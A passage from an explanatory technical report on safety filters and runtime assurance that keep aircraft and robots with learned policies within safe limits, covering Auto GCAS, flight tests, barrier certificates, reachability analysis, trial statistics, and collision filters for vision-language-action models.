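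To avoid nuisance pull-ups, the system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. Because it waits that long, the manoeuvre has to work the first time. The system releases the controls once the aircraft will clear the terrain. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or start it by hand.

A similar system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres. One manoeuvre has been enough for avoiding the ground, and Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots found it easier to trust because it is what they are trained to do.

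Auto GCAS must also not act in certain conditions. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, where a sudden pull-up could itself cause a crash, or when the aircraft is too slow. It also does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because faulty attitude data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This is reasonable in a cockpit because the pilot is still flying. A robot running on a learned policy has no such pilot, so when its filter fails, the robot should go to a safe condition rather than continue unsupervised.

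The system has saved at least 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave that count at a conference, NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article on plans to install the system in Israel's F-16s. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the same figures, as does Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS*, which describes deliveries planned for 2019 and 2020 as still to come. Either the system has saved no more F-16 pilots in at least three years, or the latest count repeats an old number.

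Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents from 2016, 2020 and 2021 that the Air Force Safety Center regards as saves by the software. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only the 2020 one definite. Manufacturers don't usually claim fewer successes than their customers do, so this makes the company's F-16 figure somewhat easier to believe. There is little doubt about the Arizona case, because the pilot was unconscious when the recovery began. According to Lockheed Martin, he came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

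### A pilot who tries to break the limits

Auto GCAS intervenes rarely and briefly. The flights by Singletary and colleagues, which supplied the earlier g-limit and altitude examples, were a harder test because the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, sometimes for minutes. The team used the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing flight software, and flew fourteen scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. In results published in 2026, they report success in all fourteen.

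Their filter, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as described above. The backup is a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. It keeps the aircraft away from the floor and ceiling and turns it away from a *geofence*, a virtual boundary on the map. The turn takes a lot of room, so the filter has to start acting far from the fence. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ) for speed V and bank angle φ, which is about 2.4 km for an aircraft flying at 200 m/s (a round number for illustration) and banked at 60 degrees.

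In one test, the pilot flew straight at the geofence. The filter gradually took over and banked the jet until it was flying along the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the forbidden side, but λ stayed close to 1 and the aircraft barely responded. In a later test, the pilot turned away from a fence and regained control. The hardest scenarios combined the fence, an altitude floor and a 4 g limit. One lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break through.

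Besides slightly overshooting the g-limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger filter would have reduced the bobbing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control. The filter also began to act rather far from the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which is dangerous. The filter was doing its job, but nobody had included a limit on speed loss in the envelope.

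Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into products, so he has an interest in the result. Still, the team discusses the flaws openly, and its plots show the oscillation and overshoots.

### What a human pilot can and can't show about learned policies

A person supplied the commands in both aircraft cases. Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and they draw the supervised controller as a black box that could be a human or a neural network. The mathematics is the same for both, so a filter that prevents any command from causing a boundary violation also works on a neural network's commands, if its model and sensor readings are right. The VISTA tests support this better than Auto GCAS does, because the pilot was trying to cause violations and the filter still worked on a real, fast aircraft.

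Tests with a human pilot leave out some of the ways a policy differs from a pilot. A pilot moves a stick by hand, which limits how fast the commands can change. A neural network can reverse its command on every cycle, which might excite vibrations that a simplified model ignores. The VISTA model treats the aircraft as a point and neglects the wind. A pilot also understands that the filter has intervened and why, whereas a policy trained without the filter may keep proposing the same blocked action or end up in a situation it has never seen. The pilot was also a second safeguard, and ended one VISTA test by taking control back from the filter.

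The limits in these tests were also easy to measure. Aircraft sensors measure altitude and position accurately, and a geofence doesn't move. A household robot has to find a child's hand with a camera before any filter can protect the hand, and the tests on these two aircraft don't show how well that works.

The team tested only fourteen scenarios and chose them by hand, so the results can't really be used to estimate a failure rate. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of what the aircraft might meet, fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%.

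*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AI has since flown the same aircraft, using infrared sensor data to steer the X-62 into position against a T-38 jet. This is evidence that software can fly the aircraft, but not that a filter can keep it inside the envelope. A next experiment could repeat the fourteen scenarios with a learned policy trained to break the limits.

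### Choosing a fallback

Every filter relies on a condition in which the robot can safely remain. For a warehouse robot on wheels, that is usually standing still with the brakes on. The fallback can also be a motion that repeats safely. In examples from Hobbs and colleagues, a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, may circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft flying near another may coast in an orbit that never meets it.

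A load can change which fallback is safe. Suppose the wheeled robot is carrying an open pan of hot oil, 28 cm across. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the oil by about 11.5 degrees, which raises it by nearly 3 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can raise it further. If the pan is nearly full, the emergency stop spills oil on the person the robot is trying to avoid. Braking at 1 m/s² halves the rise, but at a speed of 2 m/s it doubles the stopping distance from 1 m to 2 m, so the robot has to keep farther away or drive more slowly while it carries the pan. The filter therefore needs data on what the robot is holding. A gripper that opens when it loses power creates a similar problem, so it needs a spring or lock to keep it closed.

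Balancing robots are even harder to keep inside the envelope. In a common simplified model of walking, the body is a weight on a light, stiff leg. With the weight 0.9 m above the floor, an uncorrected lean doubles about every 0.2 s. To come to rest from a walking speed of 1 m/s, the robot has to put its foot down about 0.3 m ahead of its centre of mass. Unlike a cart, a humanoid therefore needs its backup controller to take at least one more step before it can stop, and the floor there has to be clear. If a toddler is sitting on that spot, the robot can't take the step safely, and the filter should have slowed it earlier.

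Standing upright isn't stable either, because a small push can topple the robot. A better backup set is standing on both feet with an active balance controller that can absorb a push of known strength. That works only while the motors have power and the controller works. The robot needs a different fallback for a failure of either, such as sitting or kneeling before a low battery runs out, or falling in the direction least likely to hurt anyone.

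This conflicts with the usual idea of an emergency stop. Under IEC 60204-1, the electrical safety standard for machinery, an emergency stop has to end with the power off, either immediately or after a controlled stop. A standing humanoid will fall if its power is cut immediately. A controlled stop would have to bring it to a posture it can hold without power, which may take a second or more. People nearby need to know that it will keep moving for that long after someone presses the button.

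ISO 25785-1, a separate safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, was still a draft in 2025. Unmanned aviation is further along. Hobbs and Li identify ASTM F3269 and its 2021 revision as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The revision allows filters that adjust commands as well as filters that switch to a backup controller.

Several limits can also require different escapes at the same moment. For example, a robot that backs away from a person may be backing toward a staircase. One solution is to give each limit its own monitor and backup, and deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. The separate parts are easier to check and replace, but the robot may break one limit while trying to stay within another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that crosses a geofence to avoid hitting the ground.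 Alternatively, a single system can consider all the limits together and reject any escape from one danger that leads into another. This system finds better escapes but costs much more to develop. A robot that works near both people and stairs needs at least those two limits in the same calculation, because backing away from a person without accounting for the stairs could be fatal.

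## How can an envelope be verified before it is approved?

Before approving an action envelope, the approver needs evidence that its limits would prevent the harm, that the software keeps the robot within those limits, and that the site meets the conditions on which both depend. No single proof or round of tests can establish all three. Proofs work best for checking the software, while checking the limits and the site conditions depends mostly on measurements.

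### Three claims that need separate evidence

A robot can obey its limits and still hurt someone. At 0.25 m/s, the reduced speed limit from the factory standard, an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the tool carries about 0.13 J of energy. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows 0.49 J when a blunt tool traps a hand, but only 0.02 J when the tool has an edge. With an edged tool, the arm would therefore carry more than six times the permitted energy while staying within the speed limit.

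Showing that the arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s is a separate task that concerns the controller and the filter. The result also depends on the speed sensor being accurate and on nobody replacing the blunt tool with a sharp one, so someone has to check both at the site.

Hobbs and colleagues similarly distinguish three kinds of checks, all of which an envelope needs. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, validation determines whether it meets the user's needs, and model validation determines how well a model represents reality.

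Engineers usually try to prove properties of the filter and the backup controller because they can't yet prove them for the policy. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), many verification tools handle only fairly small, simple neural networks, and real robot policies are more complex.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function that proves a particular controller keeps a machine out of its unsafe states. A control barrier function helps a filter choose a command, whereas a barrier certificate checks a controller that somebody has already chosen. For the robot driving at a wall, the spare distance serves both purposes:

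h = d − v²/(2a)

The function h must be negative in every unsafe state. This condition holds because d is negative once the robot has gone through the wall. The controller must also never let h fall below zero. Full braking meets this condition because it keeps the spare distance constant until the robot stops. This argument covers every speed and distance, which no number of test drives could do.

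In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) built a switching filter from such a proof. They later renamed the design Bb-Simplex. In their example, a neural network controls the voltage from solar panels on a small local grid and must keep it within 3% of 480 V. The backup is a conventional voltage controller, and they used software to find barrier certificates for it. The certificates have between 41 and 92 terms, so deriving them by hand would be tedious.

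Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts the value of h one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the backup takes over. A second check switches control if the grid might leave the range where that error bound holds.

Damare and colleagues tested the monitor with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 simulated runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 steps, and the voltage would otherwise have exceeded its limit after an average of 130.2. The monitor therefore interferes very little, but it leaves a margin of less than 9 milliseconds if the proof overlooked something.

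The proof also treats the grid model as exact. In the configuration used for that test, the model's voltage differed from a more realistic simulator's by at most 0.08%. The monitor switched 0.46% below the limit, so the error probably fitted within the margin. A later version of the work, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, explicitly allows for model error if engineers can bound it.

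### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state a machine could reach within a given time, allowing for uncertainty. Suppose the wall robot's speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s and its brakes deliver between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². It will stop between 0.82 and 1.23 m ahead. If the wall is 1.3 m away, the robot will stop before reaching it for any speed and braking rate in those ranges.

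For most machines, software can't compute the exact set, so it computes a slightly larger one. This errs on the side of caution, but it may reject safe movements.

The monitor also has to check whether the backup controller could still save the robot from wherever the untrusted policy takes it. Some designs predict only what the policy will do and switch to the backup if the robot would hit something. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a design can switch too late. At 2 m/s, the wall robot needs 1 m to stop. A monitor that looks 0.3 s ahead would still approve it 0.7 m from the wall, because it would travel only 0.6 m in that time.

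### Checking each escape instead of proving the controller

A barrier certificate requires a backup controller simple enough to analyse. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by relying on escapes that have been checked and stored, so it can tolerate a backup controller that is often wrong.

The safety proof assumes that the robot starts with a plan that would keep it safe forever, such as standing still. The monitor replaces a plan only with another that it has shown to be safe forever, so the robot always has a safe plan, however badly the two controllers behave. Miller and colleagues list this design as safe only if the backup controller can recover from every safe state. The theorem doesn't seem to need such a strong condition, since it already assumes a safe plan at the start.

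Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that all flew toward the centre of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor added, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. With the monitor and 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. A margin of half a foot is enough only in a simulation where the monitor's model matches the aircraft exactly. The allowance for error is in the required minimum itself, which is three times the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision.

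This approach moves much of the work from the design stage to the robot's computer. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute escape for 15 aircraft would take about 16 s, but the controllers chose new commands every 2 s. Faster code would presumably shorten the check a lot. If a check runs out of time, the aircraft follow the stored plan, so slow computing would delay their progress without making them unsafe.

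### Case study: an arm that may touch people

Thumm and colleagues' system, SARA shield, applies reachability analysis to a Schunk robot arm working beside a person. About 167 times a second, it computes everywhere the arm and each part of the person's body could be before the arm stops. If the two could touch, it works out whether the arm might trap the person against a table or another part of the arm. The arm may continue only if its energy is below the limit for that kind of contact. Otherwise, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

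The limits come from the draft of the new factory standard and from injury experiments. The limits for sharp tools are the least certain, because they depend on the assumption that human skin behaves like an animal's dew claws.

To test the enforcement, the researchers had the arm strike a force-measuring instrument five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of these 100 readings exceeded its limit. They also had the arm hit pendulums of six different masses. The energy transferred, calculated from the height of the swing, was always below the limit they had set.

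The researchers read too much into the pendulum result. They argue that the arm's energy can't have exceeded the pendulum's, but conservation of energy implies only that the pendulum can't have gained more energy than the arm had. The two energies are nearly equal only if the masses match and the collision is elastic. One pendulum's mass (4.13 kg) was close to the arm's effective mass (4.26 kg), but the researchers suspected that the faster collisions weren't elastic. The test still shows that little energy reached the pendulum, which matters for injury, but it doesn't confirm how much energy the arm had.

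The site assumptions have the weakest support. The proof requires a tracking system with a known maximum error and delay, and a map of everything the arm could trap someone against. It also assumes that people don't push themselves into the arm and that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. The fixed value for factory cells rises to 2.0 m/s within half a metre, where this arm often works, so 1.6 m/s looks too low for a quick reach. In the force tests, the researchers entered the person's position by hand, so they didn't test the tracking.

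In simulations with recordings of six people doing five tasks, the arm with SARA shield covered 92.6% of the movement it would have made without any protection. A method that stops the arm before any contact achieved 59.2%, and a fixed stop zone achieved 6.8%. On the real arm, SARA shield reached 93.7%, against 55.9% for the method that avoids contact. An approver could reasonably accept the proof and still ask for a higher hand speed and a test of the cameras.

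### Why a proof can fail on a real robot

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a proof about a model can't be relied on for a robot that differs significantly from that model. The table shows some ways the wall robot could differ from its model when moving at 2 m/s, a speed at which the proof assumes a stopping distance of 1 m.

| Difference from the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Worn brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | The robot needs 1.33 m to stop |
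| Position readings arrive 0.1 s late | The robot is 0.2 m closer than the reading shows |
| The sensor fails for 0.5 s and the filter reuses its last reading | The robot is 1 m closer than the reading shows |
| A check takes 50 ms instead of the assumed 10 ms | The robot travels another 8 cm before braking |
| A person walks up behind the robot | No command may satisfy both the wall limit and the person limit |

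Engineers can deal with most of these by adding a margin or a deadline. For example, the robot can brake whenever its newest reading is more than 0.1 s old. As with sensing delay, the margin for computing time must be based on the slowest check.

Limits that conflict are harder to verify. Proving separately that the robot can always avoid the wall and that it can always avoid the person does not prove that it can avoid both at once. Mehmood and colleagues warn that a filter that solves an optimisation problem on every cycle may find no solution and become unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready for that case. Someone still has to decide in advance which limit the backup should give up first.

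*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no limited set of measurements from the robot, however large, is enough by itself to fix a wrong model. Between the measured points, the robot could in principle behave in any way. If a plan takes it there, a certifier that must be right in every case has to either refuse to approve the plan or return a range of outcomes too wide to be useful.

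Engineers can extend measurements to untested conditions by assuming a limit on how quickly the model's error can change. Suppose they have measured the wall robot's brakes only at 1 m/s, where they deliver 2 m/s². If the braking can change by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, it is at least 1.5 m/s² all the way from 2 m/s to rest, and the robot stops within 1.33 m. Measurements can disprove the assumed limit but can't confirm it at untested speeds, so it needs some other basis, such as the physics of the brakes. An approver should therefore ask where each such limit came from.

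### Breaking things on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure to see whether the protection works. *Scenario testing* puts the robot through chosen situations, such as a child running out from behind a shelf. Both can reveal problems the designers left out of their model, but a passing result applies only to the faults and situations tested.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, used fault injection on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft to keep it safe.

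A badly trained network is a good fault to inject because it fails realistically, producing plausible but wrong outputs. A fuller test would also interfere with the protection itself, for example by freezing a position reading, delaying a stop command or adding a heavy load. Testing with a bad policy alone would not show how the filter handles a bad sensor.

### What clean trials show

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

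(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, we can say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule behind this estimate to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

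| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 300 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| 1 per million hours, the boundary for PL d | 3 million hours, or 1,000 robots running nonstop for 125 days |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 1,000 robots running nonstop for about 342 years |

The last row shows civil aviation's target for failures that could destroy an aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours.

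Aircraft manufacturers can't demonstrate very low accident rates by test flying alone, so they also rely on analysis. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance, presents its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement. Robot builders can likewise analyse the policy and the filter separately. If the policy proposes a dangerous command in one task out of 1,000, and the filter misses one such command out of 1,000, an accident should occur about once in a million tasks. A few thousand trials of each part could support the two one-in-1,000 figures.

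Multiplying the failure probabilities of the policy and the filter is valid only if the two fail independently. If they use the same camera, low sunlight could make the policy steer the robot toward a person and hide that person from the filter at the same time.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the robot's real work. Three hundred runs on one afternoon with one volunteer are weak evidence of how the robot will behave in other lighting or with other people. By the 3/n rule, SARA shield's 100 force readings would give a bound of 3%, but even that is too optimistic because the researchers chose the contacts and repeated each one five times.

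### Can a monitor be simpler than the policy?

Runtime assurance seems to need a monitor that engineers can verify more easily than the policy. Cofer asks whether such monitors are possible. For example, to stop a robot before it hits a child's hand, software has to recognise hands in any position and lighting. That usually takes another neural network, which leaves engineers with the same verification problem.

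For taxiing, Collins avoided this problem by monitoring the aircraft's distance from the centre line, a simple property that can be estimated without interpreting a scene as the network does. One monitor calculates the distance from GPS velocity, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third uses inertial sensors that measure acceleration. The system relies on whichever estimate has the smallest expected error. If the aircraft might leave the runway, the system first slows it down, which shortens its stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve.

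The monitors are not fully independent. The vision monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two, so one wrong reading could spread to all of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists reasons to doubt this kind of protection, including monitors that are too complex to verify and a lack of independence between sensors and monitors. It suggests using different kinds of input data and running the monitors on separate computers.

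I think Cofer's reply works for quantities such as position, speed and force, which ordinary instruments can measure in several ways, but not for judging whether a pan is hot or a person has lost their balance. Sometimes designers can replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, a laser scanner that stops the robot for any object doesn't need to recognise people, although it will also stop the robot for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

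### What the approver should see

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends building the case in modules, so that a manufacturer can use its suppliers' cases. An assumption in one module then links to the module that must justify it.

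For example, the filter's safety case may depend on a person's position arriving within 0.15 s. The camera supplier has to show that it does, and the supplier's case may depend on lighting of at least 1,000 lux. Only the site owner can show that the warehouse is bright enough. If nobody has taken responsibility for the lighting, the argument has a gap even though each company's part is sound. Collins used software to check that such assumptions and guarantees fit together. The software can find a missing link, but it can't determine whether anyone has measured the light.

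A good case also includes *defeaters*, specific reasons the argument might be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives several for monitors. For example, an overcautious monitor may cause dangerous behaviour elsewhere, such as a sudden stop in front of a forklift, or the designers may not have decided who takes over when the monitor fails.

For the warehouse robot, an approver could ask for the following.

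| Evidence | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Limits | The injury data behind each number, and any groups of people it leaves out |
| Proof | The exact statement proved, and the largest model error it allows |
| Site measurements | The longest stopping distance at full load and the longest sensing delay, both measured on this floor |
| Injected faults | Each fault tried and what the robot did, including the failures |
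| Trials | How many, under which conditions, and the resulting bound on the failure rate |
| Open assumptions | Who checks each one, and how often |

The approver can use these results to change the envelope instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For example, if the proof assumes the robot can stop from 2 m/s in 1 m, but it needs 1.3 m at full load, lowering the speed limit to 1.75 m/s would bring the stopping distance back to 1 m.

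## Do envelopes hold when the robot runs on a learned policy?

Safety filters make robots with learned policies collide much less often, but they protect only against what the robot's sensors have detected correctly. In simulated tests on cluttered tables, robots using two of the best filters still collided in about 3% and 9% of tasks. A correction can also take the robot somewhere its training never covered, so it avoids the obstacle but then fails the task.

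### From an instruction to a motor command

A *vision-language-action model* is a learned policy that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Engineers train these models on demonstrations, in which a person usually steers the robot through a task by remote control. Most of the studies below use π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence.

The model produces a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements, from each set of images. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model processes new images. In the simulations in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), a chunk contains ten movements and lasts half a second, and the robot carries out five of them, which takes a quarter of a second, before it gets a new chunk. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, so a filter that checked only whole chunks could react too late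 to someone reaching in.

The filter between the model and the motors therefore runs faster than the model. In *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the model produces a new chunk 10 times a second, the map of obstacles updates 40 times a second, and the filter runs 150 times a second. The same hand moves 16 cm between chunks, 4 cm between maps and about 1 cm between filter cycles.

Wilkinson and colleagues join the points of a chunk into a path. The filter follows that path as closely as it can, but it may leave the path whenever a safety limit requires. If the filter corrected each movement separately, the corrections could add up and make the arm drift from the model's plan.

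The filter also has to keep working when the software around the model crashes or slows down. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) split one computer into two isolated parts. One runs the neural network, and the other runs the monitor, backup controller, sensing and motor commands. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

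### How VLPSA finds the free space

On the real robot, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras map a 1.5 m cube in 1 cm cells, and software marks each cell as occupied or free. VLPSA computes a control barrier function from this map by solving Poisson's equation. The solution is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive in the free space between them, so the filter can use it as a smooth measure of how much room the robot has left.

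The filter applies this measure to hundreds of points on the surface of the arm and any object it holds. Computing it at 1 cm resolution for the whole workspace took 262 ms, which is too slow for a moving hand. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, which cuts the time to 8.5 ms.

The software has to leave the arm and the object in the gripper out of the map, or the robot would try to avoid them. It also has to leave out the item to pick up and the place to put it, because the robot must touch both. An image-recognition program locates both. If it mistook a hand for the item, the filter would no longer treat the hand as an obstacle.

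### Why 91.2% is a large gain but no guarantee

SafeLIBERO is a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to tabletop tasks, either near the target object or along the arm's path as it carries the object. Wilkinson and colleagues ran 1,600 episodes with each controller. They reran VLSA, an earlier filter that guards only the gripper, under their own test conditions.

| Controller | Task completed | No collision | Completed without collision |
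|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 with VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA, held object unprotected | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

VLPSA reduced episodes with a collision from about 1,230 to about 141. Much of the gain came from protecting the held object. VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, so the two did about equally well at finishing tasks without a collision.

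A robot that did 50 tasks a day on tables this cluttered would still hit something about four times a day. Many of these collisions would only nudge a carton, and the benchmark places obstacles where they are likely to get in the robot's way. But the simulation gave the filter noise-free sensor data, which a real robot never has.

In principle, a filter that covers the whole arm and knows about every obstacle should prevent all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why their filter did not. Some obstacles never came into view, and objects sometimes slipped in the gripper. The third reason is a fault of the simulator, which surrounds objects with simplified shapes that can be larger than the objects look. When the arm touched one of these invisible shapes, it stopped following its commands accurately and sometimes went on to hit the object itself.

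They also left out contacts in which the visible shapes never met, unless the obstacle moved. Only 41% of VLPSA's recorded contacts still counted as collisions, compared with 89% for the unfiltered policy. Counting every recorded contact would raise VLPSA's collision rate from 8.8% to roughly 21%. Leaving out these contacts seems reasonable, but it lowers VLPSA's collision rate by a larger proportion than the unfiltered policy's.

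For the tests on a real arm, the team trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl, with no obstacles on the table. In a cluttered scene, the unfiltered arm hit several objects, while the filtered arm finished without touching any. In another trial, the filtered arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way.

The computed clearance stayed positive throughout that trial. Because the clearance comes from the robot's own map, this shows only that the arm avoided everything in the map, which may have been incomplete. There were also too few demonstrations to establish a failure rate. An obstacle can still move too fast for the filter, either because the map lags behind it or the arm can't move away in time.

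### What other filters see and miss

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the policy itself to identify the object the robot is meant to touch. One small component of the policy, π0.5, gives most weight to the part of the image containing the object the arm is about to reach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this component at every step and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. If the reading is unclear, the filter treats the target as an obstacle too.

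Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. The unfiltered policy collided in 76% of episodes, averaged over the four groups of tasks. A filter that recorded the obstacle's position only at the start reduced this to 71%, and KNOWS reduced it to 27%. KNOWS takes 49 ms of each 50 ms cycle, which leaves almost no spare time. It also protects only the gripper, and the elbow and upper arm occasionally hit things.

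*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a safety filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, identifies one hazard at the start, and the software then tracks it in the camera image. Each filter check takes about 2 ms. Across six patterns of hazard movement, including a stationary hazard, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a real arm, contact with the hazard fell from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16.

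Most of the remaining collisions would have happened even with better perception. In one pattern, the arm collided in 22.4% of episodes when the filter used camera tracking and in 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion. Agarwal lists other weaknesses, such as a simplified model of how the arm's links move and commands that stay fixed between checks.

Agarwal's filter also has a dangerous fallback. When no command satisfies all its limits, it carries out the policy's original command. KNOWS stops the arm instead, which is a much better default near people. An approver should ask what a filter does in this situation, because a collision rate doesn't show this.

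The filter in *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and the held object. The paper reports that the robot avoided collisions in 97.4% of SafeLIBERO episodes but completed the task safely in only 59.4%. The proof does not cover the moment of grasping. When the gripper closes on a mug between two glasses, the filter must start protecting the mug too, and the mug may already be closer to the glasses than the limit allows.

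| Filter | What it protects | How often it updates the obstacles | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLPSA (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Whole arm and held object | 40 times a second | Hidden or very fast obstacles, and objects that slip in the gripper |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Gripper | 20 times a second | Collisions of the rest of the arm |
| Agarwal's filter | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 4 times a second, for one hazard | Every other object, and collisions of the elbow and upper arm |
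| WBAG (Zhen and colleagues) | Whole arm and held object | Once, at the start of the task | Obstacles that move later |

The collision rates don't rank the four fairly, because the researchers count collisions differently. Agarwal, for instance, counts a collision whenever the hazard moves more than 1 mm, while Zhen and colleagues monitor all objects that aren't part of the task.

### When a correction spoils the task

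A policy works best in situations that resemble its demonstrations. Suppose the arm moves straight from a sponge to a basket in every demonstration. If a box is in the way, the filter may push the arm 20 cm to the left, where the cameras show a view that was not in the training data. The policy may then produce useless movements, or keep steering back toward the box while the filter keeps blocking it. Engineers call this mismatch between training and use *distribution shift*, and in this case the filter causes it.

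In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a real arm, using a filter that guards the gripper. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. They ran each combination of task, policy and training data 20 times. Without the filter, the π0.5 policy completed 30% of the sponge runs and 45% of the drawer runs, but it hit the obstacle in every run. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle, but its success rate fell to 5% on both tasks. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 40% of runs on each task with the filter.

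The filters in the SafeLIBERO tests raised the overall success rate. This may be consistent with Huang and colleagues' result, because a collision can also ruin a task, for example by knocking over the object the robot needs. A filter helps when a small detour avoids such a collision, but their obstacle forced a large detour every time. Even on SafeLIBERO, VLPSA lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0% in the group of tasks that vary the target object.

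### Braking on the planned path

One remedy is to change the arm's speed but not its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, call this path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS. Their software turns each chunk into a smooth path. Up to 1,000 times a second, it uses SARA shield's method to check whether the arm can still stop safely on that path. If not, the arm brakes along the path and continues when the way is clear. The policy receives joint positions and images but no speeds, so slowing down does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

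In one task, the robot sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The robot completed 80% of 30 runs with PACS and 43% with a filter based on a control barrier function. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover.

Across sorting, feeding, and taking blocks from a person's hand, the policies succeeded about as often with PACS (80%) as without any filter (79%). Every run without a filter broke a safety limit at some point, while no run with PACS did. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth. The team then tried the task with a real person but did not report a success rate.

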